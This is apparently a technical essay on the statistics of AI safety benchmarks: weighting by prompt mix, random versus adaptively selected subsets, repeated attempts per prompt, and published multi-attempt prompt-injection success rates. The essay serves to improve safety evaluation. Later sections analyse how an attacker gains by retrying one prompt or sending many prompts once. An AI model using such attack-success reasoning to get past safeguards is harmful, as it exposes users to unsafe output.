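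Reweighting can correct a mismatch if the evaluator knows each prompt's group. Applying the full set's weights to each model's group rates gives 2.9% for A and 4.3% for B, which is the right order. But B's failure rate on jailbreak prompts is estimated from only five prompts. Reweighting by group also can't correct for one model getting harder jailbreak prompts than the other, because it treats all jailbreak prompts alike.

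### Different case mixes in a clinical study

*Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of models being tested on different mixes of prompts. Clinicians in more than 28 countries scored models' answers to medical questions from −2 to +2, with a score of −1 or lower counted as a failure. The questions cover 76 specialties, and different specialties chose which models to test. Models that can read images received more of the difficult image-based cases.

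The study's results table lists 12 models and gives a failure rate on electrocardiograms (ECGs), the traces of a heart's electrical activity, for five of them. Those five also have the highest failure rates for accuracy, from 26% to 42%, while the other seven range from 0% to 18%. A reader who took the table as a ranking would conclude that models able to read images give worse medical advice.

The paper warns against reading it that way, and the case mix is an obvious possible cause, but it may not be the whole explanation. For two of the five models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and QwenVl Max, the failure rate on ECGs is slightly lower than the overall failure rate for accuracy. If both columns count the same kind of failure, ECGs can't have raised those two models' totals. The breakdown by specialty complicates this further because it gives an accuracy failure rate of 86.9% on ECGs, well above the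 35% to 53% listed for the individual models.

The conditions for Simpson's paradox were present in the study, because failure rates varied greatly between groups (accuracy failures were 0.3% in endocrinology) and the models answered different mixes of cases. But the study doesn't report each model's failures within each specialty, so a reader can't tell whether any pair of models shows the paradox.

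Elhassan and colleagues don't entirely follow their own warning. In their conclusion, they describe a 10.8-point gap in harmful answers between two models (18.0% against 7.2%) as relevant to deployment. Neither model has an ECG result, which removes one source of mismatch, but they may still have answered different questions.

### Which weights to use

Stratified sampling and reweighting both estimate the full set's result, which depends on how many prompts of each kind the test's makers included. Those numbers may reflect how easy the prompts were to write or collect. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) examined 19 benchmarks and removed questions from over-represented subject areas. This substantially changed overall scores in the benchmarks where models' results were most uneven across areas.

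The obvious alternative is to weight each group by how often users actually send such prompts. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, propose this after reviewing 210 safety benchmarks. For each category of harm, they multiply the share of test prompts that a model doesn't refuse by the category's prevalence among real queries:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence.

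They apply it to published refusal rates from AIR-Bench 2024, a safety test divided into risk categories. The prevalences come from WildChat, a collection of about a million real user queries to chatbots. Yu and colleagues say the method preserves model rankings. Within a single category it must, because it multiplies every model's rate by the same number. Adding the categories together is another matter, as two models from 2024 show:

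| Category | Share of WildChat queries | Claude 3 Opus, not refused | Llama 3 8B, not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.05% | 2.2% | 10.0% |
| Hate and toxicity | 0.14% | 9.0% | 17.8% |
| Violence and extremism | 0.79% | 17.2% | 20.7% |
| Sexual content | 5.93% | 31.2% | 19.8% |
| Average with equal weights | | 14.9% | 17.1% |
| Expected per 1,000 user queries | | 20.0 | 13.7 |

(The figures come from the paper's appendix. A shorter table in its main text swaps some results for violence and sexual content.)

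Claude 3 Opus looks safer when the four categories have equal weight, but Llama 3 8B looks safer when they are weighted by prevalence, because sexual content makes up 86% of the queries in these categories and is the only category in which Llama refuses more. If the other three categories share the remaining weight equally, Llama looks safer once sexual content has more than 37% of the total weight.

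The difference between two models' overall failure rates is a weighted sum of their differences in each group. If one model is safer in every group, it is safer overall whatever the weights, provided both models get the same ones. If each model is safer in at least one group, the ranking depends on the weights. In the first example of this section, the order flips when jailbreaks make up 6.25% of the prompts. Yu and colleagues report that well-known jailbreak patterns appear in about 1% of WildChat queries. At that share, A's failure rate is 1.4% and B's is 3.1%, so A is safer, although B is safer on the test set's original mix of prompts.

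Prevalence weights are used to estimate how often ordinary use would produce an unsafe response, but they are rough. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that WildChat is not a representative sample of users. Matching categories by name is also a problem, because the sexual requests people send to chatbots may be much milder, or much easier to refuse, than those in AIR-Bench. The table's figure of 20 unsafe responses per 1,000 queries is therefore not a forecast.

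Prevalence doesn't measure harm either, and Yu and colleagues recommend taking severity into account as well. Attackers also send a different mix of prompts from other users, because they will use whatever gets a harmful answer. For that threat, the jailbreak failure rates of 40% and 10% matter on their own, and averaging them with the rates for plain requests hides the difference.

The evaluator should choose the weights before drawing the subset, because they affect which prompts to run. If jailbreaks count for 10% of the result, Neyman allocation gives them 12 of the 50 prompts. If they count for 1%, it gives them one or two. The smaller allocation is efficient for estimating how often ordinary users get an unsafe response, but it leaves almost no information about which model better resists an attacker.

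## Random subsets of six published safety benchmarks

The worked examples so far used invented failure counts. Spagliardi and colleagues made the same kind of comparison with real ones. They collected models' responses to six published safety benchmarks and checked how well small subsets of the prompts reproduced each full set's ranking of the models.

Random subsets often did well. On the largest of the benchmarks with open-ended answers, 38 random prompts out of 5,694 were enough to rank ten models in nearly the right order. But the ten models differed widely in safety, so this result is much weaker evidence that a subset can correctly rank two models that are close in safety.

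### What the study measured

Responses to four of the benchmarks came from HELM Safety, a public collection of test results. AIR-Bench 2024 has adversarial prompts in 314 risk categories, Anthropic Red Team has hostile dialogues written by people, HarmBench has direct harmful requests, and SimpleSafetyTests has 100 prompts in five areas of harm. A response counted as safe only if the judge gave it the highest grade.

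The other two benchmarks are multiple-choice, and Spagliardi's team ran them itself. SafetyBench has questions about safety in seven categories. The biology part of WMDP tests knowledge related to bioweapons, so a correct answer counts as a failure.

For each benchmark, the study set aside ten models at random and used the others to find which prompts were most informative. It then ranked the ten models on a subset and on the full set, and averaged the results over 70 to 100 splits.

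The measure of success was Spearman's rank correlation. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and there are n models with no ties, the correlation is

1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1)).

The rank correlation is 1 when the two orders are identical, about 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The table compares random subsets with two kinds of selected subset. An adaptive method picks prompts for each model as the test proceeds, and a fixed selection gives every model the same prompts.

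| Benchmark (prompts, models) | Subset size | Random | Adaptive | Best of five fixed selections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 (5,694, 82) | 6 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| | 38 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Anthropic Red Team (1,000, 77) | 51 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| | 260 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| HarmBench (400, 77) | 9 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| | 17 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| SafetyBench (11,435, 29) | 68 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
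| | over 3,000 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| SimpleSafetyTests (100, 77) | 20 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| | 63 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| WMDP, biology (1,273, 29) | 78 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| | 234 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The last column slightly overstates how well fixed selection would do in practice, because it shows the best of five methods and an evaluator wouldn't know beforehand which one that would be. For each benchmark, one size is the smallest at which the adaptive method reached 0.90 (on SafetyBench it never did), and the other is the largest tested before random subsets caught up with it. Most rows therefore show sizes at which random subsets still did worse than the adaptive method.

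### How selection works

The adaptive method rests on item response theory, which psychologists developed for scoring exams. The theory gives each model a single number θ for how safe it is, and gives each prompt two numbers. The difficulty b is the value of θ at which a model has an even chance of responding safely. The discrimination a measures how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. The probability of a safe response is

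P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Take two prompts of difficulty 0, a sharp one with a = 2 and a blunt one with a = 0.5. The chances of a safe response are:

| | θ = −1 | θ = 0 | θ = 1 | θ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp prompt | 12% | 50% | 88% | 99.8% |
| Blunt prompt | 38% | 50% | 62% | 82% |

Fisher information measures how much information one response gives about θ, and in this model it equals a²P(1 − P). For a model at θ = 0, it is 1 for the sharp prompt and 0.0625 for the blunt one, so one response to the sharp prompt gives as much information as 16 responses to the blunt one. For a very safe model at θ = 3, the sharp prompt's information falls to 0.01, while the blunt prompt's falls only to 0.04. If a model is almost certain to handle a prompt safely, its response gives almost no information about θ, even if the prompt separates other models well.

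The best prompts therefore depend on the model, which is the reason for choosing them adaptively. Spagliardi and colleagues took their procedure from Fluid Benchmarking, which Hofmann and colleagues developed in 2025 for tests of ability. Before it starts, the evaluator estimates a and b for every prompt from earlier models' responses. For each new model:

1. Start with θ = 0, the average under a bell-shaped starting assumption with a standard deviation of 1.
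2. Calculate the Fisher information of every unused prompt at the current θ, and run the prompt with the most.
3. Label the response safe or unsafe and re-estimate θ.
4. Repeat until the budget runs out.

If the first prompt is the sharp one above, a safe response raises the estimate to about 0.52 and an unsafe one lowers it to −0.52. The next prompt will probably be harder after a safe response and easier after an unsafe one. The standard error of θ is 1/√(1 + total information), so informative prompts reduce it quickly.

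Fixed selection uses the same earlier responses to choose one subset for all later models. One method in the study builds the subset one prompt at a time, each time adding the prompt that most reduces the standard errors of the earlier models' θ values. Anchor Points, which Spagliardi's team adapted, groups prompts on which the same models tend to fail, runs one prompt from each group and weights it by the group's size. tinyBenchmarks, an earlier method for tests of ability, uses item response theory to estimate the full score from a small set of representative questions.

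These methods rely on assumptions that a random draw doesn't need. A single θ can't describe the earlier pair of models, where A was safer on plain requests and B was safer on jailbreaks. A model's responses also affect the estimate of θ only through a weighted count of the safe ones, where each prompt's weight is its discrimination. Two models with equal failure counts can therefore get different values of θ, which is how the method separates the 67 models that score above 95% on Anthropic Red Team. But a prompt's weight reflects how well it separated earlier models, not how harmful a failure would be.

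Adaptive testing also loses some of the benefit of pairing, because two models may get different prompts. The comparison then depends on accurate estimates of prompt difficulty.

### Where selection helps

Selecting prompts helps most when the subset is very small. Ranking the models on six adaptively chosen prompts from AIR-Bench worked about as well as ranking them on a random subset several times larger. On SimpleSafetyTests, 20 selected prompts gave 0.91 or 0.92, compared with 0.75 for 20 random ones.

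On HarmBench there was hardly any advantage. A few prompts are probably enough there because the models' scores are more widely spread. Only 19 of the 77 models score above 95% on HarmBench, compared with 67 on Anthropic Red Team, where 51 random prompts gave only 0.78. Spagliardi and colleagues suggest instead that HarmBench is easy to shorten because the models differ little on it. That seems backwards, since 17 prompts could not rank ten models so well if their failure rates were nearly equal.

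The same reasoning may explain why random subsets catch up at about 50 prompts on AIR-Bench. No model scores above 95% on that benchmark, and 50 ordinary prompts may be enough to rank ten models whose scores are far apart. The study instead attributes the result to larger random subsets happening to include the few highly discriminating prompts. But 50 prompts are less than 1% of the benchmark, so a random subset of that size would contain very few of those prompts.

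The SafetyBench results are a reason not to rely on adaptive selection. With more than 3,000 prompts, the adaptive method reached only 0.82, while random subsets reached 0.97. Adaptive selection ranks models by θ, which isn't quite the quantity that the full-set ranking uses, and it tests them on an unrepresentative set of prompts. A random subset's failure rate equals the full set's on average, so adding prompts reliably brings the two closer.

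### The case for small random subsets

Random subsets reached a rank correlation of at least 0.90 on all six benchmarks with 38 prompts from AIR-Bench, 260 from Anthropic Red Team, 17 from HarmBench, about 556 from SafetyBench, 63 from SimpleSafetyTests and 234 from WMDP. These total 1,168 of 19,902 prompts, or less than 6%. An evaluator could get an approximate ranking on all six with only slightly more prompts than the full Anthropic Red Team benchmark contains, and would learn far more about where each model is weak than from a precise ranking on one benchmark.

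The evaluator also doesn't need earlier models' responses. Spagliardi and colleagues recommend item response theory mainly for benchmarks that will be used repeatedly. For a single comparison, estimating the item parameters a and b could take more work than it saves.

Results on tests of ability are similar. Ling and colleagues compared random subsets with several selection methods on 70 benchmarks. With a tenth of the questions, random subsets had an average error of 3.2 percentage points on text benchmarks, compared with 3.3 for tinyBenchmarks and 6.8 for Anchor Points. However, the selection methods used only five earlier models, and they improve when given more.

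*Rethinking LLM Evaluation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the best case for selecting questions rather than drawing them at random. It uses models' results from a large public leaderboard to search for subsets that predict full scores. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, 100 selected questions gave a prediction error of 1.7 points, about the same as 250 random ones. But two other selection rules in the comparison did far worse than random sampling on the general-knowledge test MMLU, with errors of about 6.8 points from 500 questions, compared with 1.2 for random subsets. Random sampling therefore takes more questions than the best selection rule, but avoids the risk of using a bad one.

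A small random subset is therefore often enough to sort a varied group of models into broadly safer and less safe ones. A team choosing which of twenty candidate models to test fully has little reason to run thousands of prompts on all of them.

### Errors that models share

Random subsets occasionally give much larger errors than usual. Ling and colleagues attribute these errors to models failing on the same prompts, so that an easy subset makes all of them look safer than they are. They call the average of the models' errors in a subset the common shift.

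Suppose M models have equally variable scores, with standard deviation σ across prompts, and every pair has correlation ρ. For a subset of k prompts from N, the standard deviation of the common shift is

c × σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/M), where c = √((N − k)/(k(N − 1))).

The factor c includes the finite-population correction.

If ten models each fail on 5% of 1,000 prompts, with a correlation of 0.5 between models, then on a random subset of 50 prompts each model's score has a standard error of 3.0 points and the common shift has a standard deviation of 2.2 points. Testing an unlimited number of similar models would reduce that standard deviation only to 2.1 points, because the first ρ under the square root doesn't depend on M.

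In any subset, the average size of the ten errors is at least as large as the common shift. In this example, the most likely average error calculated from the formulas is about 2 points, but the average error exceeds 5 points in at least 2.5% of subsets. These figures assume bell-shaped errors, which is a rough approximation when each model fails on only two or three prompts in the subset.

The shift has less effect on a comparison of two models. If an easy subset lowers both failure rates by 3 points, from 12% and 10% to 9% and 7%, both scores are wrong but the gap is still 2 points. When the two scores are equally variable, the error in the gap has a variance of 2(1 − ρ)c²σ² by Miller's formula for paired differences.

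For the ten models above, this gives:

| Correlation between models | Common shift | Error in the gap between two models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 points | 4.2 points |
| 0.5 | 2.2 points | 3.0 points |
| 0.8 | 2.7 points | 1.9 points |
| 0.95 | 2.9 points | 1.0 points |

The more often the models fail on the same prompts, the larger the common shift and the smaller the error in the gap. Most of the shift cancels out when an evaluator claims that A fails less often than B, but all of it affects a claim that a model fails on less than 5% of prompts.

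This protection is limited, because at a correlation of 0.5 the gap is only as certain as one model's score, and at lower correlations it is less certain. At the correlations of 0.38 to 0.65 in the ORCA calculation test, the gap's standard error would be 111% to 84% of a single score's.

The shift also has to affect both models equally. In the earlier example with plain requests and jailbreaks, one extra jailbreak in a subset of 50 raises A's expected failure rate by 0.78 points and B's by 0.14, so A's rate minus B's rises by 0.64 points.

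To reduce the tail of large errors, Ling and colleagues propose a method called BestRand:

1. Draw a random pool of prompts four times the size of the intended subset.
2. Run five inexpensive models on the pool.
3. Draw 128 random subsets from the pool and keep the one on which those five models' scores are closest to their scores on the whole pool.
4. Run the models of interest on that subset.

This method cut the error from 3.5 to 2.9 points on text benchmarks, averaged over six subset sizes. It is designed to reduce the common shift, but much of that shift cancels when two models are compared, so the method probably helps less with ordering a close pair. It also makes some subsets more likely than others, so the exact reversal rates calculated earlier do not apply to it.

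### What a high rank correlation says about one pair

With ten models, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers Spearman's correlation from 1 to 0.988. Swapping first with second, third with fourth and so on puts every model in the wrong place, but the correlation is still 0.94. Moving the safest model down to fourth gives 0.93, the average for 38 random AIR-Bench prompts. With a correlation of 0.75, close to the figure for six random prompts, the safest model could be ranked seventh.

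The published figures are also averages over many subsets, but an evaluator usually draws only one. The correlation depends on which models are compared, too. Adding a few very unsafe models raises it, because they rank last on any subset, but it doesn't help distinguish the two safest models.

The calculation from the second section shows what happens to a closer pair. Suppose two models fail on 30 and 20 of 1,000 prompts and share 10 of those failures. Both would be among the 67 models above 95% on Anthropic Red Team, and if those 67 were spread evenly, about a dozen others would rank between them. At the two subset sizes from the study, the results are approximately:

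| Random prompts | Rank correlation for ten models | Correct order for this pair | Tie | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0.78 | 48% | 34% | 18% |
| 260 | 0.96 | 81% | 10% | 10% |

Even with a correlation of 0.96, a subset fails to put this pair in the right order about one time in five. The failure rate would be higher for models that are next to each other in the ranking.

None of the six safety benchmarks has published results for models ranked next to each other, but a document-processing test has. In *PubTables-v2*, Smock, Sokolov and colleagues (2025) scored systems on how accurately they extract tables from 7,680 pages. They then drew 1,000 random subsets at each of several sizes and counted how often the systems kept their full-set order.

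Subsets of 63 pages put about 90% of all pairs of systems in the right order, but only 67% of pairs next to each other in the ranking, where guessing would get 50%. Fewer than 1% of these subsets reproduced the whole ranking. Accuracy on neighbouring pairs rose to 76% with 500 pages and 90% with 4,000 pages, which is more than half of the full set. Even with 4,000 pages, only a third of the subsets reproduced the whole ranking.

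The systems' scores run from 0.22 to 0.96, so most pairs are easy to order. But in the results, Claude Opus 4.6 scores 0.9106 and GPT-5.4 scores 0.9102. If the analysis included both, that pair alone would make the complete ranking wrong in many subsets.

These percentages don't apply to safety tests. Table extraction gives every page a graded score, so exact ties are rare, but two models that rarely fail will often tie on a small set of harmful requests. The difference between all pairs and neighbouring pairs should still appear in any test where some models' scores are far apart and others are close.

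Another measure, Kendall's rank correlation, is easier to convert into the share of model pairs in the wrong order. If there are no ties, it equals 1 minus twice that share. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark*, report a value of 0.89 for the top ten models when they keep a random half of their 899 questions, drawn separately within each discipline. That means 5.5% of pairs are reversed, or two or three of the 45 pairs.

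The top model leads by 3.25 points and keeps first place in 94% of these subsets. But Jin's team also warns, based on a run it calls preliminary, that the test can't distinguish models less than about 2 points apart. Seven of the nine gaps between adjacent models in the top ten are smaller than that.

A large subset also agrees with the full set partly because it contains much of that set. The correlation of 0.96 for SimpleSafetyTests comes from 63 of its 100 prompts. It shows that adding the other 37 would rarely change the ranking much, but not that a new set of 100 prompts would give the same ranking.

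### Prompts chosen on older models

Selected subsets face a further problem if the models change. Spagliardi and colleagues split their models at random, so the ten held-out models were about as old as the models used to choose the prompts. In practice, an evaluator chooses prompts using last year's models and then tests this year's. Spagliardi and colleagues warn that difficulty and discrimination describe how a particular group of models behaves and are not fixed properties of the prompts.

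Ling and colleagues tested this directly on benchmarks of ability, by choosing questions with older models and measuring the error on newer ones:

| Method | Average error on newer models |
|---|---|
| BestRand | 1.7 points |
| Random | 2.0 points |
| ZipBench | 2.2 points |
| tinyBenchmarks | 2.3 points |
| Anchor Points | 8.2 points |

ZipBench picks representative questions by grouping similar ones. On text benchmarks it had been slightly better than random subsets at every size except the largest, but it lost that advantage here. All the methods that learned from past results also did worse than random subsets when the new models came from different developers' families or had much higher or lower scores.

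For ZipBench and tinyBenchmarks the difference is small, 0.1 to 0.3 points. The experiment also measured errors in scores, not rankings, so a method could do badly on it and still order two new models correctly. The results are a reason to doubt that savings measured on one generation of models will last, but they don't show how often selected safety prompts would put two models in the wrong order.

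Jin and colleagues expect a similar problem with their own test. They kept only questions that at least three of five leading models got wrong, so the test's difficulty depends on what those five could do at the time. They plan to release a new version once any model scores above 70%.

A fixed subset of safety prompts can become less useful in two ways. Developers may fix the jailbreaks that separated older models, so that every new model resists them and the subset produces ties. A new model may also fail on prompts that all earlier models handled safely. The fixed selections in the study can't detect these new failures, because they discard any prompt on which responses hardly vary between models. With the numbers of models in the study, the cut-off removes exactly the prompts on which every model got the same label.

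If 20 of 1,000 prompts are of this kind, a random subset of 50 has about a 65% chance of including at least one, while a subset chosen by these rules would include none.

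## One attempt per prompt or many

The calculations so far assumed that a model either always fails or always passes a given prompt. But a model's responses to the same prompt vary, so each prompt has a probability of failure, and a single response gives only a rough idea of that probability.

Suppose model A fails 1% of the time on every prompt, while model B always fails on 3% of prompts and never fails on the rest. An evaluator who runs each prompt once will find a failure rate of about 1% for A and 3% for B, but can't tell from the results that A can fail on any prompt while B fails only on a fixed set.

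### Variation between prompts and between attempts

Let p be the probability that a model fails on a given prompt, and let p̄ be the average of p over the full set. The variance of a single response to a randomly drawn prompt is p̄(1 − p̄), which splits into two parts:

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of (p − p̄)² + average of p(1 − p).

The average of (p − p̄)² is the variation between prompts (Wang's data noise), and the average of p(1 − p) is the variation between attempts at the same prompt (his prediction noise). Model A varies only between attempts (0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099), because all its prompts have the same p. Model B varies only between prompts (0.03 × 0.97 = 0.0291), because each prompt's outcome is certain.

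If an evaluator makes K attempts at each of n prompts, the variance of the failure rate is

(between-prompt variance + between-attempt variance / K) / n.

Extra attempts per prompt reduce only the between-attempt part of the variance. The variance of the difference between two models splits the same way. Its between-attempt part is the sum of the two models' between-attempt variances, which pairing can't reduce because the models' responses to a prompt vary independently of each other. Pairing does reduce the between-prompt part, which is the variance of the difference in p.

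On 100 random prompts, the standard error of the difference between A and B is 1.97 points with one attempt per prompt, 1.73 with ten and 1.71 with a hundred. These figures don't include the finite-population correction.

New prompts do more than repeated attempts. With a budget of T responses per model, n is T/K, and the variance becomes

(K × between-prompt variance + between-attempt variance) / T.

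For a fixed total number of attempts, the variance of the estimate is smallest with one attempt per prompt. A second attempt at a prompt already used is as useful as an attempt at a new prompt only if the between-prompt variance is zero.

Suppose the full set has 1,000 prompts and B always fails on 30 of them. A should rank as safer because its average failure rate is lower.

| Prompts × attempts | Responses per model | Correct order | Tie | Reversal |
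|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 100 | 78.8% | 12.6% | 8.6% |
| 100 × 10 | 1,000 | 88.3% | 1.8% | 9.9% |
| 1,000 × 1 | 1,000 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

Ten attempts per prompt turn most of the ties into correct orders but don't make reversals any rarer. About 4% of subsets contain none of B's 30 prompts, and B will look perfectly safe on those subsets however many times the evaluator runs them.

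If an evaluator only wants to compare the models on the full test set, repeated attempts become worthwhile once the evaluator has run every prompt in it, because they are then the only way to make the comparison more precise.

### How much responses vary in practice

Wang had about 1,000 answers from each model to each problem in MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. In paired comparisons, the standard error from variation between attempts was about twice that from the choice of problems. He estimates that averaging over many attempts on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, reduces the smallest detectable difference from 8 points to between 2 and 4.

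Whether results vary more between attempts or between questions depends on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about computer code, most of the variation at a temperature of 0.8 was between attempts. At 0.2, most of it was between questions, though the total was about the same.

An evaluator who makes only a few attempts per prompt also has to correct the estimate of between-prompt variance, because chance differences between attempts look like differences between prompts. Wang's uncorrected estimates had a typical error of 70% with five attempts per question, even with 2,000 questions.

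In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) gave 876 harmful requests to four small models (7 to 12 billion parameters) to measure how much the responses vary. Each model answered every request 20 times, using five random seeds (the numbers that start the random number generator) at each of four temperatures. Another model labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

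For Llama 3.1 8B, a single attempt agreed with the majority label of all 20 attempts 92.5% of the time. Larsen also compared a single attempt with the majority label of five attempts at the same temperature, and they agreed 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. These figures are slightly too high because the single attempt counts toward the majority.

A single pass gives the correct failure rate on average. In any one pass, some prompts fail that usually pass and others pass that usually fail, but these errors partly cancel, so the 92.5% doesn't mean that the measured failure rate is wrong by 7.5 points.

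The majority label is also a poor standard for safety. Model A fails 1% of the time on every prompt, so its majority label would be safe on every prompt and its measured failure rate would be zero. More attempts would only make that result more certain. An evaluator who makes repeated attempts should report the share that failed.

Larsen's results also allow a rough estimate of how much of the variance on a safety test comes from differences between attempts at the same prompt. At temperature 1, the most common label for a prompt covered 92.6% of Llama's five attempts on average. If the only labels are "refused" and "not refused", the between-attempt variance is at most 0.074. Llama refused 79.3% of the time overall, so if that rate was similar at every temperature, the total variance was 0.793 × 0.207 = 0.164. Differences between attempts then account for less than half of the total at temperature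 1 and, by the same calculation, less than a tenth at temperature 0.

The choice of prompts therefore affects a single model's score on these requests more than the choice of attempts does. Wang's finding is about the difference between two models' scores, where much of the variation between prompts cancels, so the two results don't conflict.

The variation between attempts was also concentrated in certain topics. Larsen called a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses had the same label. By that measure, 89% of the 112 copyright requests were unstable, but none of the 15 requests about self-harm were. A single attempt may therefore be more reliable for plainly dangerous requests than for requests overall.

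### Three attempts against a hundred

*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) tested whether models that look similar after a few attempts per prompt still look similar after many. It ran four models on about 225 prompts from AIR-Bench 2024.

In the shallow phase, each model answered each prompt three times at temperature 0. In 81.7% of prompt–model pairs, none of the three answers failed. Three of the four models had failure rates of roughly 7% to 11%, and the fourth had a rate of 31.9%.

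Three safe responses to a prompt are weak evidence that a model will reliably handle it safely. A model with a 10% chance of failing on the prompt gives three safe responses in a row 73% of the time, and even one with a 63% chance does so 5% of the time. After 100 safe responses in a row, an evaluator can rule out failure probabilities above about 3% with 95% confidence.

The deeper phase ran each of the same prompts 100 times at temperature 0, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8. Broadwater reports that models that scored similarly in the shallow phase had failure probabilities in the deeper phase that differed by up to a factor of two, and that some models changed places in the ranking.

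The evidence for that is weaker than it sounds. The models weren't very similar to begin with, since 7% and 11% differ by a factor of about 1.6, and the fourth model failed about three times as often as the others. The study doesn't give each model's failure rate in the deeper phase, so readers can't check which models changed rank or by how much. It also counts some incoherent answers as failures, though these aren't necessarily unsafe.

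Broadwater also claims that estimates of the failure probability from a few attempts are systematically too low, and reports that the estimates rose with more attempts. But the expected share of failed attempts is the same after three attempts as after a hundred. The share of prompts that have failed at least once must rise with more attempts, and this different quantity can put the models in a different order.

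### When more attempts change the order

If attempts are independent, a prompt with failure probability p produces at least one failure in k attempts with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k.

For models A and B, the average over prompts is:

| Attempts per prompt | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 3% |
| 3 | 2.97% | 3% |
| 4 | 3.9% | 3% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 3% |
| 100 | 63% | 3% |

A is safer up to the third attempt, and B is safer from the fourth. B's figure never changes because it fails on the same 3% of prompts every time. In general, if two models have the same average failure rate, the one whose failures are spread more evenly over the prompts will fail at least once on more of them.

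For a user who sends each request once, the relevant figure is the rate for one attempt, which makes A safer.

B is safer than A only against an attacker who wants one particular harmful answer and has to keep repeating the same prompt. With 100 attempts, this attacker has a 63% chance of getting the answer from A, but only a 3% chance of having picked a prompt on which B fails. An attacker who will settle for any harmful answer can send 100 different prompts once each, which succeeds 63% of the time against A and 95% of the time against B.

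In a large deployment, both models will almost certainly fail at least once, so the probability of at least one failure no longer distinguishes them. If a million users each send one request of this kind, A will give about 10,000 unsafe responses and B about 30,000. The failure rate per attempt therefore matters again, unless the failures are so severe that even one is unacceptable. B may be easier to repair, though, because its developer can look for the 3% of prompts on which it always fails.

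Larsen's results show that a large gap between real models could disappear in this way. Qwen 3 8B refused 92.5% of the time and Gemma 3 12B refused 78.5%, so 7.5% of Qwen's responses and 21.5% of Gemma's weren't refusals. But 27.7% of prompts had mixed labels for Qwen, compared with 18.4% for Gemma, and a prompt with mixed labels must have at least one response that isn't a refusal.

Over 20 attempts, the share of prompts with at least one such response was therefore between 27.7% and 33.8% for Qwen, and between 21.5% and 39.0% for Gemma. Qwen's 14-point lead shrank to at most 11 points, and may have become a deficit. The published totals are not enough to tell which model is safer against someone who asks 20 times.

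Larsen also estimates how many attempts an attacker would need. Among the 454 prompt–model pairs with at least one full compliance, the median was two attempts. This suggests the models complied about half the time on a typical prompt in this group, so the median mostly describes prompts they often answer, not ones they nearly always refuse.

### Multi-attempt rates in system cards

Some developers now publish results for different numbers of attempts, mainly for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or email. They usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of attack goals that the attacker achieves within a given number of attempts.

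Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 gives rates for one and 15 attempts on a test by the security firm Gray Swan. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes them for Opus 5 and its predecessor, Opus 4.8. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives these rates for an earlier Gray Swan test of Opus 4.5. VentureBeat reports them for Opus 4.6 operating a computer through a graphical interface, with extended thinking and without added safeguards.

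The last column shows what the rate would be if every goal were equally difficult and attempts were independent, as they are for model A:

| Model | 1 attempt | Several attempts | If all goals were equally difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7.2% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38.2% |
| | | 63% within 100 | 99.2% |
| Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | over 99.9% |

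Every published rate is below the figure in the last column, which suggests that some goals are much harder than others. These models therefore fall between A, which fails equally often on everything, and B, which always fails on the same prompts. Learning between attempts can't explain the shortfall. Many such attacks change their approach after each failure, so the attempts may not be independent, but an attacker who learns from failures should succeed more often than the last column predicts.

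Opus 5 does better than Opus 4.8 at both one and 15 attempts. Only their rows come from the same test, and comparing attack success rates across tests raises further problems.

An attack's success rate on one attempt doesn't determine its success rate over many. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 gives the average success rate of hidden instructions as 3.77% for the Sol version and 2.94% for Luna. If attempts are independent, Sol's rate after 15 attempts at each goal could range from 3.8%, if attacks always succeed on some goals and never on the others, to 44%, if all goals are equally difficult. Luna's could range from 2.9% to 36%. Luna is safer on average, but a reader can't tell from these averages which version would better resist an attacker who tries 15 times.

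### From a small test to a large deployment

A small test may find no failures in either model, even if both would fail once millions of people use them. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict such failures from the prompts that came closest to producing one.

They call the failure probability of a prompt its elicitation probability. Instead of recording only whether a prompt failed, they measure this probability, which may be tiny, and look at how the largest values grow as the number of prompts increases. The method has four steps:

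1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test prompt.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to the rarer prompts expected in a larger deployment.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. It implies that −log p for the worst prompt shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

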